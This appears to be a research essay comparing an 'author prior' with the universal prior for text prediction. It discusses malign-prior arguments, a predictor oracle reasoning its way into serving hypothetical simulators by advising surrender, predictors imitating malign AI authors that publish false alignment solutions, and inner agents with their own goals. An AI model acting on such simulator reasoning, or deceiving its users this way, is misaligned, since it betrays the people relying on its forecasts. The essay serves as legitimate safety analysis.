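
The new weights change the forecast of whether the next 1,000 words contain "upon". The chance is 56% before anyone reads the passage, 18% if the passage has no "upon", and 91% if it has four.

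If Hamilton and Madison are the only candidates, each "upon" multiplies the odds on Hamilton by 18, which is 4.2 bits of evidence. Every 1,000 words of text multiplies the odds on Madison by 17, however many times "upon" appears. Two uses in 2,000 words therefore leave the odds almost unchanged.

Some features don't help distinguish the two men. Their sentences in the undisputed papers, for example, averaged 34.55 and 34.59 words. Other features are misleading because they vary with the topic. The rate of "war" depends on whether the essay is about the army or about voting, and Mosteller and Wallace considered such words dangerous and avoided them. In the author prior, the topic is part of the setting, and a model that ignores the setting will mistake a change of topic for a change of author.

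The formula for P(x given a) also affects the result. Hamilton's use of "his" varied far more from passage to passage than it would under a Poisson distribution. Assuming a steady rate would make a cluster of "his" seem like much stronger evidence than it is, so Mosteller and Wallace also tried a distribution in which a writer's rate can change between pieces. They concluded that Madison wrote all 12 disputed papers. Time magazine reported odds of 80 to 1 for the least certain one.

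### Thirty-three bits for a person

Under an author prior, locating author a takes -log2 p(a) bits. If each of the 8 billion people alive has the same weight, picking out the writer takes about 33 bits. PRB's *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?* estimates that about 117 billion people have ever been born, and picking out one of them takes about 37 bits. Scientific American's *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?* suggests that 117 billion is far too low, but doubling it would add only one bit.

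Equal weights are crude because some people write much more than others. A columnist who produces one in every million documents should have a weight of one in a million, or 20 bits. If the writer could be in any of a million equally likely situations, specifying hers takes another 20 bits, bringing the total for an average person to 53 bits.

A direct world program needed about 330 bits for the coordinates alone, and its read-out rule may have needed thousands. An author prior doesn't have to specify physics, coordinates or a read-out rule, because P(x given a) already describes how people turn thoughts into text.

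A short text is enough to make up for the 33 bits. Suppose the writer's own habits predict her text better than another person's would, by a tenth of a bit per character. Her lead over that person reaches 33 bits after 330 characters, a sixth of a page. If the other person's style is closer to hers, so that the difference is only a hundredth of a bit per character, it takes 3,300 characters, which is less than two pages.

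Real texts do identify people this quickly. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested whether large language models, neural networks trained to predict the next word in a huge body of text, could name the writer of a single text without web access, a list of candidates or writing samples. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 named the reviewer behind 55% of 15,000 anonymous reviews for a 2020 machine-learning conference. Neither the reviews nor their authorship had ever been public.

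Correctly naming a reviewer from one review singles out one person among 8 billion, so the review can supply nearly all of the 33 bits. Many of those bits come from its subject. If 8,000 people were qualified to write such reviews, knowing that the reviewer is one of them would give 20 bits, and the style and opinions would have to supply only the other 13.

Identification fails for unfamiliar writers. Desai and colleagues found that another model, Claude Opus 5.5, did not identify the writer of any of 91 stories by people unknown to it. An author prior can still make useful forecasts without identifying the writer. If 1,000 similar people fit the writer's pages equally well, about 10 bits of uncertainty about the writer's identity remain, but this harms the forecast only where those people would continue the text differently.

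### Where the complexity went

The 33 bits select an entry from a list of people, but somebody has to supply that list and a rule for how each person on it writes. That complexity has moved into the choice of prior, so comparing 33 bits with the thousands in a direct world program doesn't show that the author prior is simpler. A program inside the universal prior that used this list and rule would have to contain both, and every bit of them would count toward its length.

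*Personality Latents* (2026) is a small working system that describes each person with a profile of 128 numbers. One network turns each of a person's posts into a list of 512 numbers, and a second network combines up to 32 such lists into a profile. An adapter then converts the profile into 24 vectors and places them in front of a language model's prompt, where they act like instructions about whom to imitate. The language model stays fixed. Training the other parts takes about 17 hours on one graphics processor, and refining one person's profile takes about 30 seconds.

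So most of the bits go to the general model of writing, and adding a person to it takes few more. This model has about three billion parameters, which at 16 bits each come to 48 billion bits, 10,000 times the length of the writer's 300 pages. A shorter description of human writing may well exist, but nobody has one.

The figure of 33 bits doesn't include the bits needed to store the profiles. A profile of 128 numbers takes 2,048 bits at 16 bits each, so profiles for 8 billion people take about 16 trillion. One could avoid storing them by spreading the prior over all possible profiles. The usual rule of ½ log2 n bits for each fitted number then gives about 1,230 bits for a writer with 600,000 characters of text. This is more than 33 because the prior now covers everyone who might have lived, most of whom never did.

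Whether we can leave the general model out of the count depends on what the prior is for. Someone who already knows that people write books, and roughly how, has no reason to include that knowledge in every hypothesis. But the universal prior was attractive because it assumed so little, and an author prior assumes more. Readers who agree with Sterkenburg about built-in assumptions will mind this less than those who want one objective standard.

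### A billion documents

The comparison changes when the text is a large collection. Suppose one computer holds a billion documents by 100 million people. A direct world program has to locate that computer only once. With Hutter's 16,000 bits for the laws, 330 for place and time and 8,000 for the read-out rule, it needs about 24,000 bits for the whole collection. An author prior that draws a new author for each document needs 33 bits per document, or 33 billion bits in total.

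That makes the world program look more than a million times shorter, but the figure leaves out two large amounts of information. One is the order of the documents. A billion documents can be arranged in (10^9)! orders, so specifying one takes 28.5 billion bits. The author prior needs no extra bits for this, since its 33 bits per document already specify whose work comes next. The world program needs the 28.5 billion bits if a physically random process shuffled the collection. But most computers shuffle with a fixed routine that starts from a short number, and a program that simulates the computer needs only the bits of that number to reproduce the order.

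The world program also has to produce the people who actually exist. Specifying 100 million authors takes 4.6 billion bits, using the earlier figure of 46 bits for the quantum chance in each conception. A prior built on a list of real people already includes those outcomes. The table leaves out the unpredictable part of the prose itself, which adds to both totals.

| Billions of bits | Direct world program | Author prior |
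|---|---:|---:|
| Laws, location and read-out rule | 0.00002 | given in advance |
| Chance events behind 100 million authors | 4.6 | given in advance |
| Author of each document | follows from the simulation | 33 |
| Order, after a physically random shuffle | 28.5 | included above |
| Total after a physically random shuffle | 33.1 | 33 |
| Total after a computer's fixed shuffle | 4.6 | 33 |

The near tie after a random shuffle is a coincidence of these particular numbers. With ten times as many authors, the world program would need about 41 billion bits more. With a fixed shuffle and the figures in the table, it stays ahead by about 28 bits per document.

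An author prior can recover some of this by not treating documents as independent. Once most of the authors have appeared, picking one of 100 million known people takes 27 bits instead of 33, and fewer if documents from one website are next to each other.

Shared events are harder to handle. Suppose a million articles report an election result that takes 10 bits to specify. A simulation specifies the result once, but a prior that draws authors independently has to specify it a million times, which takes 10 million bits. To avoid this, the prior must place its authors in a common world, so that the first article makes the result probable in all the others. Its hypotheses then begin to model events as well as people.

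How well a prior predicts prose matters more than any of these differences. At one bit per character, a 5,000-character document takes 5,000 bits to encode. An author prior that predicts prose better by a hundredth of a bit per character would save 50 bits on that document, more than it uses to specify the author.

### Hidden concepts and hidden authors

The idea that a predictor must infer a text's hidden cause is older than language models, but two papers gave it its present form. In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) wanted to explain why a language model can pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt. Given a prompt with "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", GPT-3 completed "Marie Curie was" with "Polish", though nobody had trained it to learn from examples.

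In their explanation, a concept θ, such as "short biographies that go from name to nationality to occupation", is first drawn from a prior p(θ), and then the words of the document are drawn given θ. The probability of a document is the average of p(document given θ) over all concepts, weighted by p(θ). Replacing concepts with authors gives the formula for the author prior. To predict the next word well, a model has to infer which concept is behind the document, and it can infer the concept behind a prompt in the same way.

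A prompt is an unusual document because it jumps from one example to an unrelated one. Xie and colleagues proved that inference still settles on the right concept as examples accumulate, provided each example gives more evidence against every rival than the abrupt transitions can obscure. If each example provides 2 bits of evidence against a rival and the transition obscures half a bit, the right concept gains 1.5 bits per example and overcomes a 33-bit disadvantage in 22 examples.

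The theorem assumes that the true concept is in the class and that the model has learned the distribution of documents exactly. In experiments on small artificial datasets, two kinds of network learned from prompts, as predicted, but failed to when the data had no hidden concepts. Larger networks learned better from prompts even when they predicted the training text no better, a result the theory does not cover.

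*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) treats the hidden cause of a text as a person. In this account, a person drawn from a population has beliefs and desires, which lead to an intention to communicate, and that intention produces the words. A language model is trained only on the words of many such people, mixed together.

Andreas tested the idea on an imaginary encyclopedia. A third of its authors believe one set of propositions, a third believe another, and a third believe both sets even where they conflict. Each of 10,000 articles lists ten propositions that its author believes, with no author label. A small network learned to predict the articles. A linear test on the network's internal state at the fifth token recovered the author's type with 98% accuracy.

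We can check this against exact inference. Suppose the two sets are equal in size and do not overlap, and each token is one proposition. An author who believes both sets has a 1/16 chance of writing five propositions from the same set, and then looks like a believer in that set alone. No method could avoid that error without making more errors elsewhere, so the best possible accuracy is 1 − 1/48, or 98%. In this toy world, the network extracted about as much about the author as the text contained. When Andreas set its internal state to the average for the first type of author, 89% of its output matched that type.

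Later work keeps the structure and changes what the hidden cause includes. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) treats the cause as a concept that the model learns in training and a prompt activates. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, average over speakers' emotions, beliefs and goals. They warn that a few demographic facts fit a great many people, so two runs from the same description may produce speakers who contradict each other. This is not necessarily a model error, since each run may have drawn a different person.

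Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), who credit Andreas among others, widen the class again in *The Persona Selection Model*. They say that a language model learns to simulate fictional characters and AI systems as well as real people. This class is larger than the one in an author prior, so the argument for zero weight does not automatically apply to it.

A trained network also has no list of authors with a weight beside each name. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes its inference as amortised, which means that the network learns a general rule of inference once, during training, and reuses it on each new prompt. The network never applies Bayes' rule to an explicit prior. The formula may describe what the network computes, but nobody can read p(a) off the network or set an unwanted term to zero.

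### Human judgement as the prior

Christiano took a more direct approach in 2020. *Notes on Learning the Prior* explains his argument that fitting a neural network to data uses the wrong prior and that this is a safety problem. Suppose every husky in the training photographs stands on snow. A network may learn the rule that any photograph with a white lower half shows a husky, which a person would reject even without knowing what a husky looks like.

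He argues that the universal prior goes wrong because a random program is a poor guess about the world, and an intelligent agent can make a better one before seeing any data. The agent can consider only worlds that explain why it exists and in which its actions matter. If describing the agent takes fewer bits than its better guesses save, the universal prior will predict the data through the agent.

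*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* gives a toy example of this detour. In an imaginary programming language, every letter of code must be written ten times, except inside quotation marks. The shortest way to write almost any program is to put Python code in quotation marks and call a command that runs it. The command takes about 44 characters, so it shortens any program with at least five letters of code. Most programs would therefore bypass any safety features the imaginary language had.

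Christiano proposes starting with a prior so good that no agent inside it could be expected to do better. He calls such a prior competitive. It can still be imperfect, as any real network would be. An author prior would be competitive for the writer's book if it already included everything that agents could work out about which people write which texts. The agents would then gain nothing from knowing that someone is using the prior to make an important decision, because the prior would already account for that.

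His second proposal is a way to obtain such a prior from human judgement. People write a set of background notes, Z, which might contain assumptions, rules of thumb and estimates. A human judge answers two kinds of question: how plausible is Z before seeing the data, and what should one predict in a particular case if Z is true? A network f learns to imitate the answers to the second kind. A search then looks for the notes with the highest value of

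log Prior(Z) + the sum of log f(y given x, Z) over all the past cases.

For the book, each case would be a page y and the pages x before it, and Z would describe the writer and her plans. Prior(Z) then corresponds to p(a), and f to P(x given a). Suppose the judge assigns a weight of 2^-20 to notes that describe the book as a retired judge's memoir, and 2^-30 to notes that add that each chapter follows one court case. The longer notes start 10 bits behind. If they improve the forecast by two bits a page, they are 590 bits ahead after 300 pages. The judge never has to take in all the pages at once, because each question concerns a single (x, y) case.

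The network still has to generalise, but only to questions like the ones people have answered. The notes and the judge's reading of them carry lessons from the past to the future.

Searching over texts may be far harder than fitting a network directly, and Christiano admits that the simple version only matches a person who has read a few pages of notes. To go further, Z would have to be too large for anyone to read, with a second network producing any part of it on request. People would judge Z through debate, in which two AI systems argue about a forecast and cite short passages from it, or through amplification, in which a person answers a hard question by dividing it among AI assistants. Both methods would have to supply correct prior probabilities as well as correct answers. Christiano was excited by the approach but did not claim to have shown that it could work.

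Rare failures are another difficulty. One commenter imagined a network trained on N human answers and then used on 10N more questions from the same pool. If it gives a disastrous answer to each question with probability 1/(10N), it has a 90% chance of getting through training without one and a 63% chance of giving at least one in use. Christiano agreed that his method guarantees quality only on average and that something else must deal with failures too rare to appear in training.

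Another commenter asked how a network could be used to learn a safe prior if its own implicit prior might already be malign. An agent able to steer the network's ordinary predictions would have the same reason to steer the prior the network was learning, and to make that prior look harmless to anyone who inspected it.

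## Checking whether strategic agents return through the author prior

An author prior excludes agents in other worlds by giving their programs zero weight. This protection lasts only while the prior covers only human writers, and there are practical reasons to widen it. No model of human writing fits perfectly, people paste computer output into their texts, and AI systems now write much of what people publish. A predictor that reasons well enough might also infer that such agents exist, whichever prior it starts with.

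### When a program overtakes the authors

A cautious designer might mix the author prior A with the universal prior M, in case the text turns out to have a pattern that no human author explains. If M gets a small share ε of the starting weight, the mixture gives a text x the probability

(1 − ε) × A(x) + ε × M(x).

Inside M, a program q of L bits contributes about 2^-L × q(x), where q(x) is the probability that q gives the text. It outweighs the author prior once ε × 2^-L × q(x) exceeds (1 − ε) × A(x). Taking logarithms gives the overtaking condition:

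(loss of A on x) − (loss of q on x) > L + log2((1 − ε)/ε).

The left side is the author prior's total excess loss, in bits. The right side is the program's length plus an adjustment for the mixing weights. This adjustment is 10 bits if the author prior starts with 99.9% of the weight and 20 bits if it starts with 99.9999%.

Suppose the author prior loses 0.001 bits more per token than the program does, where a token is the unit of text that a language model reads, about four characters of English. The writer's 300 pages contain about 150,000 tokens, so the excess is 150 bits, far too little for a program thousands of bits long to overtake the author prior. Over 10^12 tokens, the excess is 10^9 bits. A direct world program of 24,000 bits would have overtaken the author prior after 24 million tokens, or 160 such books.

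A smaller ε hardly delays this. To offset an excess of 10^9 bits, ε would have to be about 2^-1,000,000,000, which is effectively leaving M out. The estimates for direct world programs and agent-controlled programs are all far below 10^9 bits, as is the 5,000-bit text-only program in the earlier example. A program for a trained network with three billion parameters is longer, at 48 billion bits, if it has to list every parameter.

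The excess is a net figure, so any bits that a world program loses to quantum chance reduce it. Even so, 0.001 bits per token is not a high estimate. In the example with a billion documents in a computer's fixed shuffle, the author prior lost 28 billion more bits than the direct world program, or about 0.02 bits per token.

Honest programs overtake the author prior too, so with a large collection, the forecast comes from whichever program would have won the earlier comparison under the universal prior alone. Suppose the text-only program improves on the author prior by 0.0005 bits per token, and any program that simulates our world improves on it by 0.001. With Hutter's 16,000 bits for our laws and a long read-out rule, the agent-controlled program is 16,111 bits long and the direct world program is 24,330. Ignoring the mixing weights, the text-only program takes the lead after 10 million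 tokens and the agent-controlled program after 22 million. The direct program never catches up, because it is 8,219 bits longer than the agent-controlled program and predicts no better. With a short read-out rule and a longer program for the agents' world, the direct program is 73 bits shorter than the agent-controlled program and takes the lead after about 24 million tokens.

The mixture is slow to switch to a model that has started predicting better. *Catching Up Faster by Switching Sooner* (van Erven, Grünwald and de Rooij, 2008) shows this with Oscar Wilde's novel *The Picture of Dorian Gray*. It compares a model that predicts each character from the previous one with a model that uses the previous two. The simpler model predicted better for the first 100,000 characters and built up a lead of about 40,000 bits. The other model then predicted better but didn't close the gap until character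 310,000. For the 210,000 characters in between, a Bayesian mixture followed the worse model.

Van Erven and colleagues propose putting the prior on sequences of models instead of single models, which lets the predictor switch almost as soon as another model starts to do better. This improves accuracy, but it would weaken the author prior's protection. A program that had predicted badly at first would only have to make up for its own length and the few bits that specify when to switch, not for its early losses.

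The alternative is to leave out the universal prior M and give up its bound on total loss. Hutter proves such bounds in *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet* for mixtures whose class contains the true distribution. An author prior has no such guarantee if its class lacks the true source. Its excess loss can keep growing as the text does, whereas M's average excess loss per symbol tends to zero, as *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) explains.

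The author prior sacrifices little accuracy on ordinary prose. An excess loss of 0.001 bits per token lowers the probability of the correct token by 0.07% on average and adds up to half a bit over a 500-token page. The prior sacrifices much more on text that follows a rule that no author in its class uses. For example, if a file contains a million digits of pi and the prior's authors pick digits at random, the author prior loses 3.3 million bits, while a short program that computes pi loses almost nothing.

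### Authors who can run any program

Including authors who use computers is the obvious remedy, but it can bring back the whole universal prior. A person can publish the digits of pi by running a program and pasting in the output. If the class lets its authors run any program, and gives each program of length L a weight of about 2^-L, it includes all the universal prior's programs at about their original weights, now attributed to human authors.

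The agent-controlled program can enter the author prior as the output of a person who runs it, which adds only 53 bits. Picking out one person takes 33 bits, and specifying that the document is the output of an arbitrary program takes another 20 if one document in a million is. This brings the 16,111-bit program to a total of 16,164 bits. At an excess of 0.001 bits per token, the additional 53 bits delay its takeover by 53,000 tokens, about a third of the writer's book.

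Quotation causes the same trouble. If an author may copy any source, one possible author is a radio astronomer who transcribes a signal that could come from any process.

Whatever class the designer chooses, excluding the agents means giving up M's loss bound on some texts. A prior that matched the bound on every computable text would have to learn to predict the output of agent-controlled programs, because those programs are computable sources too.

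One restriction is to admit only computations that somebody could have run, weighted by how often people run them. Spreadsheets and programs that compute pi would get substantial weight. A program that simulates a universe until its inhabitants simulate ours would get none, because no computer on Earth could finish it. Quoted sources would need a similar rule that requires each source to be either another author in the class or an instrument, such as a thermometer, from a fixed list.

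*Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* considers whether limiting computation would help a predictor model a nearby person instead of aliens. A limit rules out simulating the aliens in full, but it still allows a program that reasons about them and guesses what they would write, and Kosoy has argued that a predictor would do this. A human-only class addresses this problem because it treats someone who writes what they imagine distant simulators want as an ordinary human author. That author gets only the small weight that such people have in the population, and a short description of the simulators' universe does not increase it.

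It is harder to restrict the world the authors live in. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, doubt that a capable language model could simulate one author at a time, because what people write depends on their surroundings. They expect such a model to represent the author's immediate surroundings in detail and distant events more roughly. An author prior that predicts news or correspondence well will also need a model of the shared world, and that model needs its own prior.

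If the designer uses the universal prior for that purpose, Dai's reconstructions return. The authors in them are human and write as humans do, so they qualify for the class, but a civilisation outside can change their pages. To exclude these reconstructions, the designer has to build into the prior the assumption that nobody outside the authors' world interferes with it. That assumption is reasonable for predicting a book, but evidence can never overturn it. If it is false, the prior will still treat every interference as something a human did.

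In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter argue that a learner imitating humans would not favour outside agents even if its hypothesis class included them. They compare the hypothesis that intelligent beings broadcast samples from important and exploitable worlds with one in which the data are a sample from such worlds but no beings are involved. They consider the second hypothesis, a version of Cohen's search program, much simpler. They add that if the first were simpler, people ought to believe it about their own lives too.

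They also argue that the need to specify a location gives the beings no advantage, because beings who sample a world must also sample a place in it. This argument is right about the choice of a text, but it does not cover the read-out rule, which the beings don't need. The reply therefore works best for a learner whose data are easy to read out of the world.

### Deceivers who exist in this world

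An author prior rightly includes human writers who deceive their readers, such as a memoirist who wins their trust over 300 pages and then asks for money on page 301. But if an agent in another universe forges page 301, the forecast is wrong because the writer never types the forged page.

AI systems are now also a large group of authors. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) analysed 5.1 million web pages from 2019 to 2026. They estimate that 24% of the pages in an August 2026 crawl contained text that AI had written or edited, up from almost none before 2022. The share has grown by about eight percentage points a year since January 2025, and ranged from 12% on the most widely linked sites to 28% on the least linked.

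Other estimates differ mainly because they count different things. Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, found significant signs of AI authorship on 10% of English-language pages in July 2026, and on more than a third of those published since ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The figure for newer pages comes from a small share of pages, because only 10% to 15% have a publication date in their code, according to Pew Research Center, which ran the study. Both teams used the same detector, but Visokay and colleagues also used a second one on English pages and corrected for pages that detectors miss or wrongly flag.

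The share is even higher among new articles. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) reports that Graphite, a marketing agency, analyzed 55,400 articles and listicles. It found that about half of new ones have been mainly AI-generated since early 2025, with no clear rise over that period.

A human-only prior fits AI-written text badly. If AI systems wrote 24% of 10^12 tokens, and the prior lost an extra tenth of a bit on each of those tokens, the excess would be 24 billion bits. That is far more than the overtaking condition requires, so leaving AI authors out could let arbitrary programs back in through the mixture. Giving AI systems 24% of the weight adds only 0.4 bits of loss for each human author.

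AI authors are also easy to single out. If 100 systems wrote equal shares of that 24%, each would have a weight of 0.24%, or 8.7 bits, compared with 33 bits for one person. (The instructions that a user gives the system are part of its situation and take more bits.)

A designer who wants only human authors could build the prior from text published before 2022. For newer text, the boundary between human and AI authorship is unclear because some people use AI for outlines, some for first drafts and others for corrections. Including people who use AI would also let in much of what AI systems write.

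This matters for another argument by Cohen and Hutter. They observe that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, so a system that did so would be a very poor imitation of a human. An accurate imitator of humans should therefore not take such control. But a predictor trained on today's web also learns to imitate AI systems, and the observation about human history does not apply to them.

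### Asking for work beyond human ability

Hubinger and colleagues explain how AI authors could make even an honest predictor dangerous. They treat a language model as a predictor that infers what part of the world produced a text and continues it accordingly. A user can exploit this by writing the opening of a document that a very capable author would have written.

When prompted with the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, replied that there was no single solution, which is how an ordinary article with that title might begin. Adding to the title that this was a technical report from ARC, an alignment research organisation, changed the kind of text the model predicted, and it wrote an introduction that promised a full solution.

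The risk comes from asking a predictor for a text beyond human ability. In 1990, the best explanation for an exceptionally strong game of chess was exceptional human players. By 2022, such a game almost certainly came from a computer. Similarly, a text that no human could plausibly write is evidence for an AI author, and that AI might have harmful aims. It could publish a false solution to the alignment problem, hoping that someone would later get a copy from a predictor.

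Suppose humans have one chance in 10^12 of producing the requested text this year. The predictor assigns a probability of one in a million to a capable malign AI already existing, and a probability of 1% to such an AI publishing the text. The probability that a malign AI exists and publishes the text is then 10^-8, which makes it 10,000 times as likely as a human to be the author. If the user instead requests a text that humans have one chance in 1,000 of producing, and the probability for the AI is still 10^-8, a human is 100,000 times as likely as the AI to be the author.

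Honest AI systems as capable as the malign one would share the probability of being the author. If they were nine times as likely as the malign AI to be the author, it would still have written about one in ten of the texts that such a request produced. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that the method is safe mainly when the world would have been safe anyway, because a predictor will imitate malign AI systems if it predicts that most powerful ones are malign.

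The training data doesn't need to contain examples of a malign AI, and the predictor doesn't need to be highly intelligent. Hubinger and colleagues compare the predictor to a human researcher doing their best to act like a malign superintelligence. Nobody should trust that researcher's advice, even though they have only human abilities.

Unlike agents in other universes, these AI authors would live in our world, act through ordinary causes and leave evidence that people could find, so a correct prior should include them in proportion to how likely they are. Including them improves the forecast of a text that already exists. If the text has only been requested, there is no real page for the forecast to get wrong, and the danger is that the user follows the advice in the generated text.

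The remedy is therefore to change the request, and Hubinger and colleagues recommend asking for what humans would write in a setting without advanced AI. An author prior limited to humans builds in this condition, but it is less capable. If the user asks for a solution that no human could find, it predicts a human who is joking, mistaken or lying about having found one.

### An argument that needs no universal prior

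So far, agents outside our world have depended on short programs to gain weight. In Matolcsi's argument, they need only a predictor that takes simulation hypotheses seriously. His superintelligent adviser, which he calls an oracle, has no aims of its own and tries only to predict what people will observe. Its government must either fight its alien neighbours or give in to their territorial demands, and asks how likely the president is to approve of each choice ten years later. The oracle reasons as follows:

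1. On ordinary evidence, humans would win the war, so the president would probably approve of fighting.
2. A short simulation of an oracle at such a moment is cheap, because it needs to contain only the oracle and what it observes. There may be millions of these simulations for every real case, so this is probably one of them.
3. A likely reason to run them is to influence oracles in real worlds, which will go through the same reasoning (a tactic known as anthropic capture).
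4. The simulators' aims depend on which values are common among civilisations. Human values turn out to be unusual and the neighbours' values more typical.
5. The simulators will therefore show the president approving if the oracle advises surrender, and disapproving if it advises war.
6. Surrender is thus more likely to lead to observed approval, and the oracle reports this.

Matolcsi does not think the oracle makes an elementary mistake, since most beings in its position would be in simulations. The oracle can rely on rough guesses about other civilisations instead of calculating the universal prior. The simulators may live in a universe much like ours.

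Some invented numbers show how much the oracle has to believe. Suppose that outside any simulation the president would approve of war with a probability of 90% and of surrender with a probability of 20%. Let s be the oracle's probability of being in a simulation whose owners reward one of the two answers, and let f be the share of those simulations that reward surrender. Surrender looks better when

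s × (2f − 1) > 0.7 × (1 − s).

| Probability of a rigged simulation (s) | Share that must reward surrender (f) |
|---:|---:|
| 42% | 98% |
| 50% | 85% |
| 90% | 54% |
| 99.9% | 50.04% |

A slight imbalance in the simulators' aims is enough to change an oracle's answer if the oracle is almost certain that it is in a simulation. If it only moderately suspects this, it has to know a lot about the simulators before they can change its answer.

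Several commenters objected to the second column. One thought that living in a simulation gives no information about who runs it, because almost any civilisation could want the computing power and influence. If so, f is one half and the simulators' influences cancel out. Matolcsi replied that a superintelligence could probably learn something about the distribution of simulators' values. He added that nearly all simulators would favour handing power to an AI that works out what simulators want and serves them. Another commenter doubted that detailed, consistent simulations take few resources. If they take many, s is lower.

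Matolcsi suspects that none of this will matter in practice, at least in the medium term, and agrees with a commenter that ordinary training would not produce such an oracle.

Matolcsi's remedy is to judge decisions by their expected consequences, which requires someone to specify how much each world matters. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* warns that aliens could exploit a mistake in that specification. They could build "zoo Earths" with access to a region of space that the predictor wrongly counts as valuable. Defining importance correctly before having a reliable method of prediction seems very hard, and Christiano was pessimistic about it too.

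The author prior's vulnerability to strategic agents depends largely on who supplies the probabilities. A plain average over human writers contains no hypothesis about where the predictor is, so it gives the same forecast for page 301 inside a simulation as outside one. Christiano's version, in which a human judge decides how plausible a set of background notes is, lacks this protection. The notes could include the claim that simulators will replace page 301. If the judge gives those notes a weight of 2^-30, and they predict the first 300 pages no better than ordinary notes do, their odds at page 301 are about one in a billion. If the judge finds Matolcsi's argument convincing and gives them half the weight, the first 300 pages don't reduce it.

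### Whether human priors would resist

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, raised this question in a discussion of Kosoy's story about a summoned being that ends up serving its simulators. He found it hard to imagine being more than 95% confident in any argument about simulators and other universes. Even if every step seemed right, he would doubt that this was a sensible way to think. He was also sure that no such argument would lead him to stab his family, because his feelings about the people in front of him are much stronger than his response to an abstract theory.

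Kosoy asked Byrnes to imagine being highly confident that the stabbing would send his family to heaven and that refusing would send them to hell. She pointed out that people already cut patients open for their own good, and that some have done terrible things because they believed a god required it. Byrnes thought such people usually have more direct motives, such as mental illness or a wish to fit in.

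He then asked whether she would come to believe the simulators' story if she studied it for long enough. If so, he argued, she was on their side after all. If not, another intelligent reasoner should reject it too, and an AI with human-like priors should be as resistant as she is. An AI might invent a theory like her infra-Bayesian physicalism, or read about hers.

Kosoy attributed these doubts to not knowing the theory of simulators, which nobody has worked out, but might feel differently if it explained the exact values of physical constants that nothing else could explain. More importantly, the strength of the argument depends on who is considering it. The summoned being, unlike a milkmaid in the same world, has good reason to think that simulators are interested in it. A user and an AI could therefore share the same priors, reason equally well and still reach different conclusions.

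This weakens the case for relying on human judgement as a safeguard. People may resist such arguments mainly because few of them hold positions that simulators would care about, whereas a predictor that advises governments does. Byrnes's doubts still have some value. With the invented figures for war and surrender, 52% of the rigged simulations would have to favour surrender at 95% confidence, which is little protection. At 50% confidence, 85% would have to, and justifying that figure would take detailed knowledge of distant civilisations.

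Kosoy was less certain whether an AI could learn to reason as her theory recommends. She suspected that it could, through a hypothesis that is itself an agent, which reasons about the physical world and tries to predict well so that it gains weight among the AI's hypotheses. Humans may do physics in a similar way, and the extra effort this takes might help explain why science developed so late. But the inner agent could have its own goals, so the AI might escape the simulators' influence and come under the inner agent's instead.

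Byrnes suggested the more modest safeguard of making the AI averse to revising its picture of the world because of arguments about simulators. If such an argument seemed useful for some task, the AI would stop and ask a human. Kosoy could imagine training an AI this way but thought it would not be simple. Stopping to ask in these cases has the same weakness as a confidence threshold.

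## Judging which prior a trained language model resembles

The argument about simulated inhabitants depends on the universal prior ignoring how long a program runs. A trained language model does a nearly fixed amount of arithmetic for each token, roughly two operations per parameter, so a model with three billion parameters does about 10^15 operations over the writer's 300 pages. Simulating the observable universe, with one step for every Planck-sized cell at every Planck time, would take 2^818 steps, or about 10^246. Some models do more work by writing out long chains of reasoning before they answer, but even a million times as much is only 10^21 operations.

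So no language model contains a running universe whose inhabitants choose page 301. Such agents could still influence a model if it inferred what they would want and adjusted its forecasts to suit them.

We can tell which prior a model resembles by testing it on cases where the two priors give different forecasts. A model that acts like a universal prior should pick up any pattern that a short program can produce, whether or not people write such patterns. If that prior is malign, the model's forecasts should also shift where simulators have something to gain. A model that acts like an author prior should predict what some human writer would plausibly write next, and do badly on patterns that nobody writes. A model may fit neither description if its forecasts depend mostly on its design and the details of its training.

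### A charge for running time

The mildest way to limit computation is to penalise slow programs. In a common version of Schmidhuber's speed prior, a program of L bits that takes t steps gets a weight of 2^-L / t, so doubling the running time reduces the weight as much as adding one bit to the program's length.

This penalty is small even for very long computations. A program that simulates the universe in 2^818 steps loses 818 bits, and a text-only program that runs for 10^15 steps loses 50. The text-only program therefore gains 768 bits on both kinds of program that simulate a world. But the penalty hardly changes the agents' lead over the direct world program, because that program has to simulate our world too. If the agents' simulation of our world takes a million times as many steps as the direct one, they lose only another 20 bits, which is little compared with the 8,219-bit lead they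 had with a long read-out rule.

A harsher penalty, such as one bit per step, or a fixed limit would remove all programs that simulate universes. In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) define a version of the universal prior that allows only programs of at most L bits, s steps and n symbols of output. The probability of a text is the same sum as in M, taken over only these programs. An algorithm can compute this sum, and raising the three limits brings it closer to M. If s is 10^15, the limit excludes both the direct world program and the agents' program, so a text-only program makes the forecast.

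Computing the sum by brute force is infeasible for any interesting L, since there are about 2.5 × 10^30 programs of up to 100 bits. However, *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) presents a theorem that efficient prediction is possible if we can efficiently estimate time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a string within a time limit.

### What a cut-off leaves in

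In the comments on *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*, one reader defends a cut-off prior that gives equal weight to all programs of N bits. A predictor that needs only the first K bits leaves the other N − K free, so it appears in 2^(N−K) of the 2^N programs and has a total weight of 2^-K, as before. The cut-off prior therefore still loses at most about K bits more than any K-bit predictor that fits within the limits.

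Another reader objected that a time limit usually excludes our own universe, because it is an extremely inefficient computation. The remaining programs would not describe the world the way scientific theories do. The method would work only because it searches an enormous space until it finds something that predicts well, and what it finds might be a faster learning method with its own prior and goals. The defender was content with any computable predictor that works, and noted that most sciences also rely on approximations.

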